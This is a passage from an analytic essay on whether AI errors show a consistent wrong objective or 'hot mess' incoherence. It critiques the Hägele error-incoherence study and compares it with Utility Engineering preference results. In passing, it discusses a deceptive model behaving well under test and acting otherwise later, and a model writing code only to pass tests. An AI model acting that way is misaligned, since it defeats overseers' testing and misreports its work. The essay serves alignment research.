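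A learned optimiser with the wrong objective should make recognisable mistakes. The maze agent that learned to reach red objects would keep going to them. Hägele and colleagues therefore asked whether models fail in the same way each time they attempt a task or in different ways. They split the average error into two parts,

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the average answer and the correct one, and variance measures how much the answers differ from their average. **Error-incoherence** is the share of error that comes from variance. In the table, the correct answer is 10 and each model answers four times.

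| Model | Answers | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12, 12, 12, 12 | 4 | 0 | 0% |
| B | 8, 12, 8, 12 | 0 | 4 | 100% |
| C | 11, 13, 11, 13 | 4 | 1 | 20% |
| D | 10, 11, 10, 11 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |

Model D's total error is a tenth of model C's, but its error-incoherence is higher because bias fell proportionally more than variance. A model can therefore become more reliable while its remaining errors become less consistent. For multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues used a version of this calculation based on answer probabilities.

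The researchers tested Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters on questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge test, asking each question at least 30 times. They grouped the questions by how long the largest model reasoned about them, which was a fair guide to difficulty. Larger models were more accurate in every group. As models grew, error-incoherence fell on easy questions and tended to rise on the hardest ones, though the researchers call this rise noisy.

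The difference came from variance, which fell much more slowly with size on hard questions, while bias fell at a similar rate in all the groups. The pattern was similar on GPQA, a harder science test. Google's Gemma 3 models also became slightly more incoherent with size on the hardest MMLU questions, but Llama 3 models did not.

Reasoning length predicted error-incoherence better than model size did. Longer reasoning went with less consistent errors in Qwen3 and in the commercial models the researchers tested, including Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini. In coding tasks, errors were also less consistent when a model took more actions. Among attempts at the same question, the longer half were about as accurate as the shorter half, but their errors were less consistent.

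Giving models larger reasoning budgets slightly reduced error-incoherence in most of them, perhaps because they had more room to correct mistakes. Averaging several answers reduced it much more, but averaging can't undo an irreversible action that an agent has already taken, such as deleting a file.

*Another short critique of the Anthropic "Hot Mess" paper* suggests the effect of length could come from the questions. Short arguments may plausibly lead to only one or two of the answers on offer, while longer ones can lead to more. Longer attempts would then have more varied answers whichever model produced them. Comparing attempts at the same question doesn't rule this out.

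### Transformers that imitate an optimiser

One experiment by Hägele and colleagues seems to bear directly on the capacity argument. They trained transformers of about 47,000 to five million parameters to copy the steps of an optimiser that a programmer had written. The optimiser looked for the lowest point of

f(x) = ½(x − b)ᵀA(x − b)

where x is a list of four numbers, b is the lowest point and the matrix A determines how steeply the function rises in each direction. A had a condition number of 50, which means that the function curved 50 times as sharply in one direction as in another. The optimiser took small steps of fixed length in the steepest downhill direction.

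The training data contained roughly 80 million positions, each paired with the optimiser's next step, all written as digits. The transformers learned to predict the digits of the step. To test them, the researchers ran each model for 2,048 steps from each of 4,096 starting positions. Ordinary code added each predicted step to the current position and fed the result back to the model.

Larger models followed the original optimiser for longer and ended closer to the lowest point. Bias fell much faster than variance as size increased. Hägele and colleagues concluded that models learn the correct objective sooner than they learn to pursue it reliably over many steps. If that also held for language models, a powerful system would be more likely to fail at the right task than to pursue the wrong one competently.

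The experiment supports this conclusion less strongly than the wording suggests. The models always wrote the most probable digit, so they would produce the same path every time from a given starting point. The variance must therefore come from differences between starting points, whereas in the language-model tests it came from repeated attempts at the same problem. For example, if the lowest point is at 0 and a model starts once at −10 and once at 10 but stops halfway both times, it ends at −5 and 5. The average is correct, so all the error counts as variance, even though the model stopped too early in the same way both times.

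The bias is also hard to interpret. RobertM, in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, objected that a small model may end in the wrong place because it lacks the ability to go further, not because it is pursuing a different target. A commenter replied that the faster fall in bias is still some evidence that models learn the right target first, although the strength of that evidence is uncertain.

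Another problem with using the experiment to test the 2019 argument is that training directly rewarded the models for copying an optimiser's steps. Hägele and colleagues describe this as essentially training a mesa-optimiser, but Hubinger and colleagues were concerned with optimisers that arise because they help with some other task. The models also didn't need to compare alternatives or work out where the steps led, because they could learn which step to take from each position. The experiment therefore measures how well models of different sizes imitate a given optimiser, not whether larger models are more likely to become optimisers without being taught.

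### Do inconsistent errors rule out a stable objective?

The researchers took their results as evidence that future AI failures may resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of an unintended goal. RobertM argued that the word "incoherence" made this conclusion look stronger than it was. In ordinary English, an incoherent agent is confused or self-defeating. By the paper's definition, a nearly perfect model counts as highly incoherent if its few errors vary, and a broken model that always gives the same answer counts as perfectly coherent.

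RobertM also thought the paper had emphasised its results selectively. For Gemma 3, for example, error incoherence fell with size in four of the five groups of questions. One of the researchers agreed that the term "incoherence" had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as more precise. They changed "incoherence" to "error incoherence" in the blog post. The revised post describes the relationship between error incoherence and model intelligence as inconsistent, which fits the data better than a general claim that larger models are less coherent. Another critic argued in *The Hot Mess Paper Conflates Three Distinct Failure Modes* that the measure combines at least three kinds of failure with different causes and remedies.

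The participants then debated what varied errors show about a model's goals. The best argument for the paper came from a commenter, who said that a very capable model with the wrong objective would usually know the best way to achieve it and would do so consistently. For example, a video game agent whose designers wanted it to collect a coin learned to run to the right instead, and did so consistently. A model that picked a new objective at random each time would have trouble carrying out any long plan. Varied errors would therefore be evidence against the idea that models become capable faster than they acquire the right goals.

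Another participant pointed out that random behaviour is sometimes optimal. In rock–paper–scissors, the safest strategy is to choose each move at random, with equal probability, and a player who does so still has a stable objective. RobertM noted that a deceptive model could behave well during tests and pursue something else later. One of the researchers replied that such a model would consistently produce a particular unwanted outcome, which would count as bias. That seems right if the tests include the situation in which the model acts on its goal, but otherwise they would measure neither its bias nor its objective.

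A model with a stable objective can also make varied errors simply because it lacks skill. If the maze agent that seeks red objects is bad at navigation, it will get lost in a different place each time. Consistent errors don't prove that a model has an objective, either. A language model that always gives the same wrong date for a battle has high bias but probably no goal concerning the battle. Error-incoherence can be evidence that a model isn't competently pursuing a wrong goal on the tasks researchers test, but it can't establish whether the model contains an optimiser.

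Hägele and colleagues also argued that optimisers of a fixed loss make up a vanishingly small share of all dynamical systems, meaning systems that change over time according to some rule. RobertM quoted a reply by Claude Opus 4.5, which pointed out that the same is true of systems that write grammatical English. Training doesn't choose systems at random. Belrose and Pope found the same weakness in counting arguments for scheming, though here the count was meant to show that optimisers are unlikely. One member of Hägele's team accepted the comparison and said their point was only that any such property takes work to produce. Developers do put a lot of work into making models complete long tasks, but the researcher replied that this reduces errors overall and doesn't determine what the remaining ones look like.

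The paper further divides bias into two kinds. In the first, the model departs from the training objective, and in the second, the training objective departs from what the developers wanted. Hägele and colleagues worry that the second kind would dominate as models improve, if developers reward the wrong thing. The model that writes programs only to pass the tests would be an example. A model whose errors vary on well-defined tasks could still have this problem.

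### Preferences that become more consistent

Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, reported a trend that seems to contradict the hot-mess picture. They asked language models to choose between many pairs of possible events and tested whether a single scale of value could explain the choices. The scale gives each outcome an average value μ and an uncertainty σ, and predicts that a model will prefer x to y with probability

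P(x over y) = Φ((μ<sub>x</sub> − μ<sub>y</sub>) / √(σ<sub>x</sub>² + σ<sub>y</sub>²))

where Φ converts a difference into a probability between 0 and 1. In larger and more capable models, such a scale fitted the choices better. Cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, also became rarer. The researchers interpreted this as evidence that coherent value systems emerge with scale.

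The two sets of results are compatible because the studies measured different things. Suppose a model prefers A to B, B to C and A to C, each in 70% of attempts. Its average preferences rank the three options consistently, but it still gives the less common answer 30% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues fitted their scale to the overall frequencies, whereas Hägele and colleagues counted the variation between attempts as part of the error. A model could therefore become more consistent by one measure and not by the other.

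Researchers dispute how much the choices reveal about a model's values. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) examined evaluations of language models' cultural values and found that the answers were very sensitive to how researchers presented the questions. Forcing a choice between two options can also make a model with no real preference appear to have one.

Even stable preferences need not come from an objective that guides behaviour. A program that scored each outcome by counting its cheerful words would never produce a cycle of preferences, because numbers can always be ranked. Its preferences would fit a single scale very well without the program pursuing any goal. A larger language model may simply have a more accurate picture of what people generally regard as good or bad. To link these preferences to the capacity argument, researchers would have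 to show that a model also uses them to choose between plans when it acts.

### Size is a poor guide to capability

The 2019 argument compares models with different capacities, and many later studies use parameter count as a stand-in for capacity. Parameter count is an increasingly poor measure of what current models can do. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to algorithmic progress, but still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations in training, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026).

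Reinforcement learning accounts for part of the gap. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning, so it doesn't reflect the effects of that training. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists some of the figures from Kaplan's article. Lower loss and higher capability scores are better.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
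| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have about the same loss, but o1, which reasons in writing, scores 15.5 points higher. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower. Three versions of Claude Sonnet, from 3.5 to 3.7, also have nearly equal losses but score 130, 133 and 140.

The research group Epoch AI found in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the best score on its own capability index began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024, around the time reasoning models arrived and the use of reinforcement learning increased. The timing doesn't prove that these changes caused the acceleration, but it fits the differences in Kaplan's figures.

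Comparing an older small model with a newer large one gives only weak evidence about how size affects search, because the newer model has probably also had more outcome training and more practice at reasoning in writing. Researchers could separate these effects by giving models of several sizes the same reinforcement learning and the same limit on written tokens. They could then alter the candidates in each model's written reasoning and measure how often its choice followed the change.
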